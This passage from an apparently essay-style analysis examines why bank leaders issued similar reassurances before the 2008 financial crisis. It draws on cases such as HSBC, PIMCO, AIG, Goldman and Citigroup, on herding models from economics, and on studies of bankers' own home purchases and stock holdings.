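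Whether or not Schwartz's denial was true, the interview did not help. The Independent thought it had only drawn more attention to Bear. On March 14, Eschaton's *Say Again?* (2008) placed the report of his denial above the news that JPMorgan and the Federal Reserve were lending Bear money. Lenders would have left at once if Schwartz had admitted to a shortage, but denying it showed them that other people were worried.

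### HSBC warns first

On February 7, 2007, HSBC (2007) announced that its 2006 losses on bad loans would be about 20 percent higher than the $8.8 billion analysts expected. It said that borrowers with weak credit could no longer refinance because American house prices were rising more slowly, and that many of them would soon face higher payments when their low starting interest rates ran out.

HSBC had made some effort to look ahead. Its finance director, Douglas Flint, told analysts the next morning that the total covered loans whose borrowers were still up to date but would probably fall behind when their payments jumped. Simon Samuels, an analyst at Citigroup, called it the first profits warning "really ever" from HSBC. He asked whether it was a one-off or a "harbinger" of worse to come, and Flint told him to make his own judgment.

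A Citigroup employee discussed the danger of subprime loans with HSBC's finance director on a call five months before Prince told a newspaper that his bank was still dancing. Analysts from Merrill Lynch, Lehman and UBS were on the list for the same call. Analysts at large banks don't usually brief the trading floor, so the warning may have gone no further than a research note. But HSBC had published the warning, and any chief executive could have read it.

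It was only a weak warning about risks beyond HSBC. Geoghegan still described subprime lending as a good business and hoped to offer more of it to immigrants who already knew HSBC from home. He did stop some of the worst lending, including loans to people who stated their income without proving it, and cut back sharply on loans that came through brokers. This was a significant retreat, because HSBC had been the third-largest maker of new subprime loans in the third quarter of 2006, according to National Mortgage News.

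HSBC suffered only modestly for speaking early. The ratings agency Fitch called the news a concern but did not change the bank's rating or outlook, Investment Executive reported. East & Partners' *HSBC profit hit by bad US loans* (2007) noted that the bank had sacked its North American head, and that its 2006 profit still rose by 5 percent to $22.1 billion. HSBC's charge for bad loans grew by another 63 percent in 2007, the Birmingham Post reported, which would take it to about $17 billion. Strong earnings in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East helped offset the losses.

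New Century also disclosed unexpectedly large mortgage losses that February. It funded its lending with short-term loans, which its lenders stopped renewing, and it was bankrupt by April. HSBC had customers' deposits and profitable businesses all over the world, so nearly the same admission only embarrassed the bank.

JPMorgan is a weaker exception than people sometimes suggest. It kept far fewer super-senior mortgage slices than Citigroup or Merrill, which left it healthy enough to buy Bear Stearns in 2008. But Inside Mortgage Finance's *Subprime Problems Spread To Other Major Lenders* (2007) listed JPMorgan with HSBC and New Century among the lenders that revealed serious subprime trouble in the same week.

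### Firms that stepped back

PIMCO, one of the largest investment funds in America, had been one of the biggest managers of CDOs, which meant choosing the mortgage securities in each pool for a fee. Early in 2005, it announced that it would not manage any new ones, and it gave its reasons in public. Scott Simon, a managing director, told an industry conference that there was "an awful lot of moral hazard in the sector", meaning that people were taking risks whose losses would fall on others. He said the rating agencies were not strict enough with new kinds of loans that had little or no history.

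Armand Pastine, the chief operating officer of a rival manager called Maxim Group, answered him at the same event. He said the managers who had stayed in the business were "doing it right", and that leaving a profitable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out". *The Madness*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, records that two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs failed to make interest payments and that the rating agencies cut the other six to junk.

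PIMCO gave up the fees and kept its reputation, which Simon had said was worth more. Its departure did not slow the market. New managers kept entering, and one of them, Wing Chau, told the inquiry that fees for managing the riskier CDOs had fallen by half.

AIG had a better chance than PIMCO of stopping the market, because its guarantees relieved the banks of the super-senior risk. Cassano's unit, worried by the quality of the loans, stopped guaranteeing new subprime deals at the end of 2005. That might have ended the supply of CDOs, but the banks that made them kept more of the slices themselves. Gary Gorton, the Yale professor who had designed AIG's model for these deals, told the inquiry that he had found this "kind of odd".

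Stopping did not visibly hurt AIG, whose adjusted profit reached a record $4.63 billion in the second quarter of 2007. The guarantees it had already sold ruined it. It still had $64 billion of them on slices with some subprime mortgages behind them. AIG had not reduced that risk, but in public its managers treated the decision to stop as proof that the existing guarantees were safe.

Goldman Sachs went further. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, its mortgage department was already mostly pessimistic about subprime by mid-2006. Its executives acted that December, after the mortgage desk had lost money for ten days in a row. According to HousingWire, analysts reported on the mortgage risk to the finance chief, David Viniar, and the chief risk officer on December 13, and the firm started cutting its mortgage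 exposure the next day.

It sold what it could, even at a small loss, and bet heavily that mortgage securities would fall. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that its mortgage business had a record first quarter in 2007, mostly because of those bets.

But Goldman didn't warn anybody. It went on creating CDOs and selling them to clients, and used some of them to get rid of its own unwanted securities. In December 2006, one of its bankers advised colleagues to focus on buyers who relied on ratings, because sophisticated hedge funds would want to make the same bet as Goldman. Gary Cohn, its president, later testified that Goldman had not bet against its clients and had lost money on home mortgages over the two years of the crisis. The Senate report concluded that the firm had used CDOs to unload its risk onto clients.

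In 2010, Goldman paid $550 million to settle an SEC case about one of these deals, Abacus, and admitted that its marketing had been incomplete. It had told investors that an independent manager had chosen the assets, but not that Paulson & Co., a hedge fund with no connection to the Treasury secretary, had helped choose them and was betting that they would fail.

The same hedge fund had approached Bear Stearns first or at about the same time. Ira Wagner, who ran Bear's CDO group, told the inquiry that he had turned the deal down because it encouraged the fund to pick the worst assets it could find. This closely fits Prince's complaint, since one bank refused a bad deal on principle and another did it.

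### Two people who warned

In August 2005, long before HSBC's warning, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper to economists on whether modern finance had made the world riskier. He was speaking at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, which that year celebrated the career of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as the Fed's chairman. Rajan argued that pay in the industry rewarded risks that brought steady profits in most years and rare but enormous losses. He also thought that managers had a reason to copy one another, because it kept them from doing worse than average, and that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis.

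Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the meeting that Rajan's basic idea was misguided, and several others were dismissive. The reception was unpleasant, but Rajan kept his job and his reputation grew after 2008. India later chose him to run its central bank. He was describing incentives, not predicting a mortgage crash, so his audience could disagree with him without ignoring any particular fact. Unlike a bank leader, he also had no shareholders, traders or overnight lenders to lose.

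Richard Bowen, the Citigroup underwriter whose name Prince did not recognize, had much more at stake. He was responsible for checking the quality of the $90 billion of mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders each year. *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (Bowen, 2010) describes what he found in mid-2006. Reports to managers showed that 95 percent of the sampled loans in one large program met the bank's rules, but that figure included loans that would pass only if missing documents, such as proof of income, turned up and confirmed the lender's claims. Of every 100 sampled loans, 5 broke the rules, 55 lacked required documents and 40 were in order.

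Citigroup was selling most of these loans to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other investors with a promise that they met its standards, so buyers could make it buy back those that didn't. Bowen began warning his superiors in June 2006, in weekly reports, emails and meetings, and his manager joined in. The share of defective loans rose above 80 percent in 2007. On November 3, the day before Prince's departure became public, Bowen emailed Robert Rubin and three other senior people asking for an investigation by Citigroup officers outside his division.

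In February 2008, Citigroup reassigned the last of his underwriting duties, put him on "special projects" and a week later placed him on paid leave. In the 1980s, an Oklahoma bank had dismissed him after he tried to tighten its controls, and it failed two years later.

Bowen is the source of this account, and he had a grievance. A loan with missing papers may also still be a good loan. In 2009 Citigroup set aside $493 million for claims from the government-backed mortgage buyers, much less than the "many billions" Bowen had feared, though more claims could follow. The inquiry could check his main point against the records of the bank's own quality checks.

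Bowen's testimony also weakens one of Prince's better arguments. Prince had told the inquiry that he ordered his consumer division not to make subprime loans when other lenders were rushing in. But Bowen described another part of Citigroup's consumer business buying pools of subprime loans that other lenders had made, some worth more than $300 million. The pools failed Citigroup's minimum standards, but a risk officer had overruled Bowen's underwriters and changed many decisions from "turn down" to "approved". Even if Prince gave the order, Citigroup still ended up owning the kind of loans he had wanted to avoid.

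### Could one firm stop?

Prince claimed that if Citigroup refused bad business, somebody else would do it. The cases where others refused such business support his claim. The CDO market kept going after PIMCO and then AIG left it, and Goldman did the deal that Wagner turned down.

He also claimed that a bank that stopped would lose the people it needed to run the business afterwards. The evidence is against him, at least for mortgages. PIMCO remained one of the largest investors in the world, and AIG earned record profits a year and a half after it stopped guaranteeing subprime deals. Cassano told analysts in 2007 that his unit was still busy with shares, commodities and currencies, so its staff had other work. Citigroup's business was at least as varied as AIG's, so its staff would probably have had other work too.

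HSBC's retreat is weaker evidence because it came after the losses had started. By then, its competitors were having trouble too, and few of them could have taken its customers.

Prince, however, was talking about buyout loans, which may have been harder to give up. If Citigroup refused a private equity firm a loan, the firm could take its next merger, and the advisory fees, to a bank that had agreed to lend. PIMCO did not risk losing such clients when it stopped managing CDOs. We cannot tell from the mortgage market how many buyout bankers Citigroup would have lost by not making these loans for a year, or whether it could have hired them back.

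Citigroup could have continued making CDOs without holding so many of the super-senior slices that damaged it. A Goldman sales executive wrote in December 2006 that her firm, unlike others, had found buyers for its own. Citigroup might have done the same if it had tried early enough and accepted a lower price. Not every bank could have done so at once, since somebody had to own the slices, and Goldman sold its own while others were still willing to buy.

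## Why would bank leaders have talked alike?

For decades before 2007, economists had been explaining why bankers behave alike. Their explanations were mostly about lending, but they also suggest reasons for talking alike. Bank leaders may have feared being wrong alone, or held back bad news until a rival went first. They may have wanted to keep their staff and customers, counted on a rescue if everyone failed together, or worried that an honest remark would start a run. Or they may have read the same reassuring data. Several of these could be true of one person at the same time, so an explanation helps only if it leads us to expect something the others don't.

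### Ruined in company

In August 1931, a few weeks after a banking crisis in Germany, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* that when a "sound" banker is ruined, he is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him. The essay partly excuses the bankers, though people often quote the line as a joke about cowardice.

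Banks in 1931 usually lent no more than 70 or 80 percent of an asset's value, so its price had to fall by 20 or 30 percent before the bank could lose money. Keynes reported that the prices of raw materials and food had fallen by about 25 percent on average in eighteen months, some by 40 or 50 percent, and that shares in most countries had fallen by 40 to 50 percent. He thought this was unprecedented in modern history and that very few people had foreseen it. The bankers had trusted a margin that had always been large enough, much as the owners of super-senior slices did in 2007. Keynes's essay thus contains two explanations, fear of blame and an honest mistake that everyone shared, but he did not say how much each contributed.

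David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled the fear of blame formally in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model of reputational herding, managers who worry about their standing in the job market may ignore what they privately know and mimic other managers, which is sensible for them but bad for society. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same thing, even when it misleads them, while what other managers see is noise. Two managers who make the same mistake might therefore be able but unlucky, while a manager who makes a mistake alone looks incompetent.

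Two imaginary bankers, Anna and Ben, must each say in public whether a market is safe or dangerous. Both possibilities are equally likely, and Anna speaks first. Each banker has a 50 percent chance of being able, and nobody, including them, knows who is able. Each has private evidence about the market. Able bankers all see the same evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time, while other bankers' evidence is no better than a coin flip. Once the truth comes out, shareholders and future employers work out how likely it is that Ben is able.

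They consider four equally likely cases, one in each of the middle columns of the table. If both bankers are able, the chance that both are right is 0.80, because they share one piece of evidence. If only one is able, whether that is Ben or Anna, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If neither is able, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Across the four cases, these chances add up to 1.85. The two cases in which Ben is able contribute 1.20, so the chance that he is able, given that both bankers are right, is 1.20 / 1.85, or 0.65.

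| Result | Both able | Only Ben able | Only Anna able | Neither able | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.20 / 1.85 = 0.65 |
| Ben right, Anna wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53 |
| Both wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 |
| Ben wrong, Anna right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13 |

Being wrong with Anna barely hurts Ben, who started at 0.50. Being wrong alone ruins him.

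Now suppose that Anna has said "safe" and Ben's evidence points to "dangerous". They cannot both be able, because able bankers see the same evidence. Three equally likely cases remain, and Ben is able in only one of them. The table gives the same answer. With one piece of evidence on each side, "safe" and "dangerous" are equally likely to be true, so if Ben says "dangerous", he can expect others to put his chance of being able at 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.13 = 0.33 on average. If he says "safe", and everyone expects him to follow Anna whatever he has seen, his statement reveals nothing about his ability and their estimate stays at 0.50.

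If shareholders instead expected Ben to be honest, saying "safe" would make them think that his evidence matched Anna's, and he could expect 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.46, or about 0.56. That would give him an even better reason to follow her. Shareholders would work this out and stop expecting honesty.

The public ends up badly informed. Someone who took both reassurances at face value would put the chance of safety at 74 percent. Someone who realized that Ben was only following would put it at 65 percent, and someone who knew what both bankers knew would put it at 50 percent. The two bankers' evidence conflicts in three cases out of eight, so this would happen often. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) points out that everyone who speaks later also copies Anna, and that she is happy with this because their agreement gives her cover.

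Ben's choice depends on how much credit he would get for being right alone. In the example, people who see him be right alone put the probability that he is able at 0.53, which is lower than if he had been right along with others. That looks low, considering how Rajan's reputation grew after 2008. But Ben would speak out only if that probability were above 0.87, because the average of it and 0.13 has to exceed 0.50.

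Scharfstein and Stein believed their result required able people to make the same mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this isn't necessary if people already lean one way. Suppose able bankers see independent evidence, and everybody initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance of safety. Anna says "safe", but Ben's evidence points to "dangerous". Her statement and his evidence cancel out, leaving him at 60 percent. His standing now depends only on whether he turns out to be right. His expected standing is 0.48 if he says "safe" and 0.42 if he says "dangerous", so he follows Anna.

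In this version Ben isn't lying, since he does think safety is more likely, but nobody hears about his evidence of danger. In 2007 most people already thought American housing was probably safe, because prices had hardly fallen anywhere for years. A banker could have kept a worrying fact to himself without saying anything he believed to be false.

If bank leaders were protecting their reputations, dissent should have come mainly from people who weren't compared with them, and bankers should have been franker in private. Dissent did come mainly from outside the banks, including from Rajan at the International Monetary Fund and from the investor PIMCO. Prince privately asked regulators over dinner to make the banks stop, and his later remark about sounding like a lunatic comes close to admitting that he feared for his reputation. But this explanation only works for a banker who had evidence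 of danger, and Prince does not seem to have had any about super-senior slices until September 2007.

### Waiting for somebody else's bad news

A banker may know about a loss and keep quiet until other banks report theirs. Rajan (1994) published a theory of this, *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, eleven years before his cold reception at Jackson Hole. A bank should lend whenever a borrower's project is worth more than it costs, yet banks seem to loosen and tighten their lending together. Rajan attributed this to managers who focus on the short term and whose decisions depend on what other banks are doing. He drew evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

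Aikman, Haldane and Nelson (2010), three economists at the Bank of England, later built a version of his model in *Curbing the Credit Cycle*. In it, a bank owns an asset that has gone bad without anyone outside noticing. The bank can take the loss now or try to hide it with a riskier policy, which may keep this year's results looking good but will cost more in the long run. Investors see only the published results and judge the managers by them.

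Reporting a loss honestly hurts a banker's reputation less when investors think the economy is bad. Suppose that half of all bankers are able. In good times, able bankers never lose money and 40 percent of the others do, while in bad times everybody loses money. If investors see only a 10 percent chance that times are bad, a reported loss lowers their estimate of the chance that the banker is able from 50 percent to 18 percent. If they see a 90 percent chance, their estimate falls only to 49 percent. Each bank that reports a loss makes investors more likely to blame the economy, so the next bank's reputation suffers less if it reports one too.

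In Aikman and colleagues' model, hiding losses becomes more tempting as times get better (the "Prince constraint") and as more rivals do it (the "Keynes constraint"). Prince's name fits rather loosely. He said that Citigroup kept lending because clients and staff would otherwise leave, and he never said that he was afraid of looking incompetent next to banks with better results. Aikman and colleagues also quote his remark without its opening warning.

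Bankers' admissions came in bunches, as we would expect if they were waiting for one another. HSBC, New Century and JPMorgan disclosed mortgage trouble in the same week of February 2007, and Merrill Lynch and Citigroup announced huge losses within weeks of each other that autumn. But bankers with nothing to hide would probably have made their announcements close together too, because banks publish results at about the same time every quarter and the October rating downgrades hit them all at once.

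The months in between fit Rajan's theory less well. HSBC was one of the largest banks in the world, so its announcement should have made it easier for other banks to admit their problems. Yet in July Merrill's finance chief was still calling his firm's subprime exposure limited and contained. HSBC had blamed one particular kind of mortgage, though, so investors may have continued to blame HSBC itself.

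### Keeping up with rivals

Greenspan described the lenders' dilemma six years before Prince did. Wrightson reproduces remarks from June 2001 in which Greenspan said that experienced loan officers knew most bad loans come late in a boom. They could lend less and presumably lose market share, or keep lending and hope that borrowers repaid before the economy turned.

Foley (2010), in *The bankers who couldn't stop dancing*, complained that people hear much more about bankers' greed than about their fear. Investors compared the banks' results every quarter. Foley wrote that executives at Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch had moved late into mortgage derivatives after watching quicker rivals profit from them, and had reason to fear that angry shareholders would throw them out. Aikman and colleagues call this "keeping up with the Goldmans".

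Together with Prince's ballplayer argument about staff, this may well explain why banks kept lending, but it doesn't by itself explain what their leaders said. A bank that is still making and selling loans can hardly call them bad, because buyers would stay away and its own bankers would ask why they were still making them. If that is why leaders were reassuring, they should become less so after their firms leave the business.

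Cassano, at AIG, gave perhaps the most sweeping reassurance of 2007, although his unit had long since stopped making new subprime deals. He still had the old guarantees to defend, which suggests that a firm's existing holdings may matter more to what its leaders say than the business it hopes to win. HSBC better fits the theory that leaders reassure people to win new business, because it was retreating from the riskiest loans when it gave its warning. But it was retreating because it had already lost money, and it had to tell shareholders about the losses anyway.

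### Rescued together

When one bank fails, a healthy bank can usually buy it. When many fail at once, few healthy buyers remain, and the government may decide it has to save some or all of the failing banks. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) argued that this gives banks a reason to take the same risks, which is called collective moral hazard. The Bank of England published the paper in February 2007, the month of HSBC's warning.

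Suppose two banks each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If both fail, the government rescues them and the owners of each keep a stake worth $1 billion. If only one fails, its owners lose everything. If the banks own unrelated assets, the chance that both fail is 1 percent, so the possibility of rescue is worth $10 million to the owners of each. If they own the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail is 10 percent and the possibility of rescue is worth $100 million.

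Banks also have a reason to differ from their rivals, since a bank that survives can buy a failed one cheaply, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns. Small banks can rarely afford to buy big ones, which may help explain why Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd.

In 2012 Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole made the related argument that short-term borrowing is safer for a bank if its rivals do it too. A central bank can help banks that depend on short-term loans by cutting interest rates, but a cut affects the whole economy, so it makes sense only if many banks are in trouble.

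These theories concern what banks own and how they borrow, and they give bank leaders little reason to say anything in particular. A banker who counted on a joint rescue might reassure regulators so that they wouldn't interfere, but Prince asked them to order the banks to stop. The joint-rescue theory also fits Citigroup, Merrill and UBS poorly. These banks, which had to keep more and more super-senior slices, were large enough to hope for help even if they failed alone.

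### Afraid of starting a run

Keynes ended his 1931 essay by saying that part of a banker's business is to "maintain appearances". Bankers depend so heavily on nobody questioning their position, he wrote, that they don't question it themselves until it is too late.

Lenders do seem to pull back when they fear that other lenders will, as a nervous banker would expect. Columbia Business School summarized research on a credit registry that was about to make public what lenders knew about the companies they lent to. Once bad news about a company reached its other lenders, they withdrew credit. The announcement of the change had no effect on companies that borrowed from a single bank, which suggests that lenders were worried about one another as well as about the borrower. The study did not cover loans to banks, but large investment banks renewed much of their borrowing every day, so the danger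 to them was probably greater.

A bank has every reason to say that it is sound, whether or not it is. Lenders know this, so they should learn very little from the claim. But they would notice if a bank refused to make it, and no bank leader can risk that. Bank leaders under this pressure would sound alike even if they had never listened to one another, so the similarity would not be herding.

Bank leaders should therefore be franker when their funding is stable. HSBC had depositors, so it could survive the kind of admission that brought down New Century. Fear of a run is also by far the most likely reason for Schwartz's two denials in March 2008.

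Fear of a run doesn't easily explain Countrywide's statements. The company proved vulnerable to a run in August 2007, yet Mozilo and his risk chief had been unusually frank with investors in late July. They may not yet have seen the danger. Several of the best-known reassurances, including Merrill's, came before August 9, when banks grew wary of lending to one another. Fear of a run therefore explains the statements of 2008 much better than those of early 2007.

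### Reading the same ratings

Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for agreement that comes from common information. For example, when interest rates rise suddenly, many investors independently decide to sell shares.

Before the crisis, the evidence that bankers had in common was very reassuring. It included the AAA ratings, the long rise in house prices, and the testimony of Bernanke and Paulson.

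A banker who told investors not to worry about a lending boom would usually have been right, at least about a banking crisis. Aikman and colleagues counted 112 peaks in the growth of lending in twelve developed countries between 1880 and 2008. A banking crisis followed within five years in 30 cases, or 27 percent. In the United States, though, a crisis followed 5 of the 9 peaks.

*Foreseen Risks*, a paper written after the crisis, argues that banks make riskier loans at some points in the cycle because economic conditions change, which changes the value of the banks' future business. On this view, competitive pressure and bias are not needed to explain the pattern.

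If shared information was the main reason bank leaders talked alike, people with different motives should have agreed with them, and many did. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission did not risk losing traders or frightening lenders, yet they had reached much the same view in January 2007. This is the best evidence that bank leaders could have spoken in good faith. Stock analysts agreed too, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they may follow one another.

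However, PIMCO and Goldman Sachs drew other conclusions from much the same facts. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that investors with the same data can still differ privately about how far to trust it. A banker who doubted AAA ratings might have dropped his doubts because he could see that every other bank was relying on them.

That would be herding, but people would be copying one another to learn rather than to avoid blame. Suppose that investors decide one after another, and each has a private hint that is right 55 percent of the time. They can see what earlier investors did but not why. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if her own hint is unfavorable, because the two purchases together outweigh it. Everyone after her is in the same position, so their choices no longer reveal their hints. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that such a crowd ends up wrong 43.4 percent of the time,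 which is only slightly better than the 45 percent for one investor acting alone.

Because the crowd's agreement rests on so little evidence, a small piece of news can end it. Something like this happened in the summer of 2007, when investors began refusing buyout loans within a few weeks. Bank leaders' reassurances lasted much longer, continuing after HSBC's warning, New Century's bankruptcy and the collapse of the Bear Stearns funds. This suggests that bank leaders were probably not just learning from one another. Unlike buyers of new loans, they were answerable for assets that their firms already owned and could not easily sell.

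### Did banks move together before 2008?

Economists who look for herding in banking mostly measure lending, borrowing or profits. In credit card lending, where a bank's main rivals are easy to identify, their performance helps predict how much the bank lends next.

Aikman and colleagues looked at results instead, since banks that follow one another should earn similar returns. They compared how widely returns varied among publicly listed American banks and among the largest American companies outside finance, using both share returns and reported profits as a percentage of shareholders' money. Banks' returns were closer together on both measures, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. This was surprising because banks borrow far more than other companies, which should exaggerate the differences between them.

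The spread also narrowed during credit booms, again significantly at the 1 percent level. Measured by returns on shares, it was the narrowest on record in 2006 and 2007. British banks and the largest global banks followed much the same pattern.

Aikman and colleagues think weak banks were passing themselves off as strong ones while times were good. They acknowledge other explanations, including one in which swings in productivity narrow the spread without any herding. Banks that lend to the same home buyers would have similar results even if their managers paid no attention to each other. Share prices also tend to be calmer in good times, which may explain part of the low in 2006 and 2007. The study is some evidence that banks herded, but it cannot show which banks followed which, or why.

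This evidence is also about returns, and what bankers do can differ from what they say. In early 2007, for example, Goldman's dissent was visible in its trades but not in its speeches.

The theory of reputational herding fits talk better than it fits lending. Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about what observers conclude from an investment, not whether it makes money, so the investment works like a message they lose nothing by sending. In reality, a bank that copies its rivals' holdings puts billions of dollars at risk, while a chief executive who copies their language usually risks little at the time. If banks herd in lending despite that risk, their leaders may well herd at least as much in speech.

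Security analysts' published forecasts provide a partial check. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite several studies in which analysts tend to be wrong in the same direction. But analysts also read the same company reports, so their shared errors don't show whether they copied one another.

Executives at American companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, as Crittenden did, so a careful one will prefer phrases that nobody can disprove, such as "well positioned." Bank leaders' statements may have been alike partly because a vague sentence about one bank would fit another equally well.

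### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that anyone could work out investors' motives from their trades. A researcher can try to allow for the news that everybody saw, but managers who still made similar trades may have been learning from one another, protecting their reputations or responding to how their employers paid them. Telling these motives apart would take data on what the managers privately expected, which economists rarely have. The investigations after 2008 produced some evidence of this kind about the banks, in emails, letters and testimony.

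That evidence is good enough to judge some individual cases. Schwartz had an obvious reason to fear a run, and Cassano cannot have been protecting new subprime business, because his unit had given it up. Prince told the government inquiry nothing to suggest he was counting on a joint rescue, but a banker who was counting on one would have been unlikely to admit it there.

Reputational herding and common information are much harder to tell apart, because both lead bankers to make the same reassuring statements. A clear case of reputational herding would be a bank leader who had evidence of danger and concealed it to stay in step with the others. Goldman had such evidence and kept quiet, but it acted very differently from the other banks. A simpler explanation for its silence is that it had securities to sell and a warning would have lowered their price. Mozilo had evidence of falling prices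 and shared much of it. Richard Bowen's warnings at Citigroup may never have reached Prince.

Citigroup's October 1, 2007 figure of $13 billion in subprime exposure is the closest thing to a clear case. Crittenden, who gave it to investors, had been one of the cautious people in Prince's meetings. He may have left out the super-senior slices because no other bank was counting such things as subprime exposure. He may instead have had only mild doubts and accepted the traders' view that the slices could not lose money, and investors would have heard the same message in that case.

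## Did the bankers believe their own reassurances?

A banker who wrongly thinks his firm is safe will say much the same on an earnings call as one who is frightened and hiding it, but the two call for different remedies. Rules against misleading investors do nothing about the first banker, who believes what he says. He needs somebody to challenge his assumptions, such as a supervisor who asks what the bank would lose if house prices fell in every state at once. The second banker already suspects the answer, and the difficulty is getting that information to people outside the bank. Penalties for concealment might help, and so might protection for people like Richard Bowen, who lost his duties at Citigroup after warning about bad mortgages.

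What the bankers said after 2008 does not settle whether they had believed their own reassurances, because people facing lawsuits would rather look foolish than dishonest. Researchers have therefore studied what people in the industry did with their own money, and investigators have read what they wrote to colleagues. The financial decisions mostly suggest sincere belief, but emails from two large mortgage lenders give reason to doubt it.

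### What mortgage specialists did with their own homes

Someone who expects house prices to collapse may still keep the family home, because moving is expensive and disruptive, but is much less likely to buy a second one. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used this idea to infer what people in the mortgage securities business believed between 2004 and 2006, when prices were climbing fast. Homes make a good test because they take up a large part of a family's wealth, and people don't earn bonuses for being optimistic about their own houses.

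The researchers drew names from the 1,760 people registered for the industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had 400 whose home purchases and sales they could follow through public records from 2000 to 2010. Most were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors. Some made and sold mortgage securities, while others bought them for investors. The researchers took extra names from firms at the center of the crisis, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, AIG, Countrywide and Lehman Brothers.

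They compared these specialists with 400 stock analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also did well out of the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. They also compared the specialists with 400 lawyers of similar age in the same places who did not specialize in real estate.

The mortgage specialists did not leave the housing market early. In every year from 2004 to 2006, they were less likely than the analysts to sell a home without replacing it. They also bought more. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of an extra or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for who already owned several homes, chance alone would produce the gap with the analysts less than one time in a hundred. The smaller gap with the lawyers could be due to chance.

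The pattern was stronger where the bubble was worse. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 40 percent, a much larger swing than in New York. The specialists in Southern California outbought the local analysts by a wider margin than their colleagues in New York did, although the Californian comparison involves only 52 people. If the specialists had recognized a bubble, those in Southern California should have been the most careful.

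Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's results with what he would have made by keeping the homes he owned at the start of 2000. All three groups would have been better off doing nothing, and the mortgage specialists' dealings cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. Among the specialists, those who made and sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them. People at the firms whose shares fell furthest, such as Lehman and Countrywide, did nearly 7 points worse than people at the firms that came through best. The sellers of bad securities probably didn't know what was coming, since they lost the most on their own houses.

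The specialists' home purchases and later sales suggest that they expected the good years to last. Higher incomes might have led them to buy even if they expected a crash. The average income that they stated on mortgage applications rose by about $92,000 during the boom, or 37 percent, compared with 16 percent for the analysts. But a person who knew that his bonuses were about to stop would have bought a home that was modest for his income, and the specialists did not. Many sold their new homes in 2007 and 2008, especially those who lost their jobs.

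The researchers found little sign that the specialists planned to leave losses on their homes with the bank. In some American states, a lender can take the house when a borrower defaults but cannot easily pursue the borrower's other assets. A buyer with that plan would have borrowed as much as possible and bought in one of those states. The typical specialist borrowed about 80 percent of the price throughout, as the analysts did, and showed little preference for those states.

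This is the best evidence that the industry was mistaken, but it covers only beliefs about the kind of houses that well-paid people buy. A trader could think that loans to poor borrowers in Ohio were terrible and still see no danger to his apartment in Manhattan. The records also don't show whether anybody bet against housing in other ways, though that was hard for a private person to do. A few dozen worried people among the 400 could have stayed out of the housing market during the boom without changing the average result, and anyone who had already left the business in disgust would not have been at the conference.

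The 400 people Cheng and colleagues studied were middle managers, not chief executives. They were chosen because they priced the securities and made many of the decisions, so they should have been the first to notice trouble. Top executives rarely wrote the harshest emails that came out in lawsuits, which mocked the securities as garbage. If the specialists did not see the crash coming, it seems natural to conclude that their bosses did not either.

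### Chief executives who kept their shares

Chief executives usually own a lot of their company's stock, and American law requires them to report sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, collected these records for 95 American financial firms, including the big investment banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held stock and options worth more than eight times his pay for that year. An option lets its owner buy shares at a fixed price, so it becomes worthless if the share price falls below that price and stays there.

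A bank chief executive who foresaw disaster had time to sell his shares in 2007, but hardly any sold on a large scale. Apart from the quarter in which Lehman failed, chief executives sold around 2 percent of their holdings per quarter, and new stock grants roughly replaced what they sold. More than three-quarters reported no sales at all. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected chief executives against a falling share price while they appeared to keep their shares, and found none.

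Bank chief executives held shares in their own banks worth an average of $61.5 million at the end of 2006, and by the end of 2008 they had lost an average of $31.5 million on them. The median loss was much lower, at $5.1 million, because a few very rich chiefs pull the average up. Their options also fell sharply in value. The proportion with an exercise price above the market price rose from about 12 percent at the end of 2006 to about 70 percent two years later.

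Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in the crisis, contrary to what people who blame bankers' pay would expect. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief's stake by how many dollars he gained when the share price rose by 1 percent. Shareholder returns were 9.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the chiefs had taken risks they wrongly thought were good for shareholders and for themselves.

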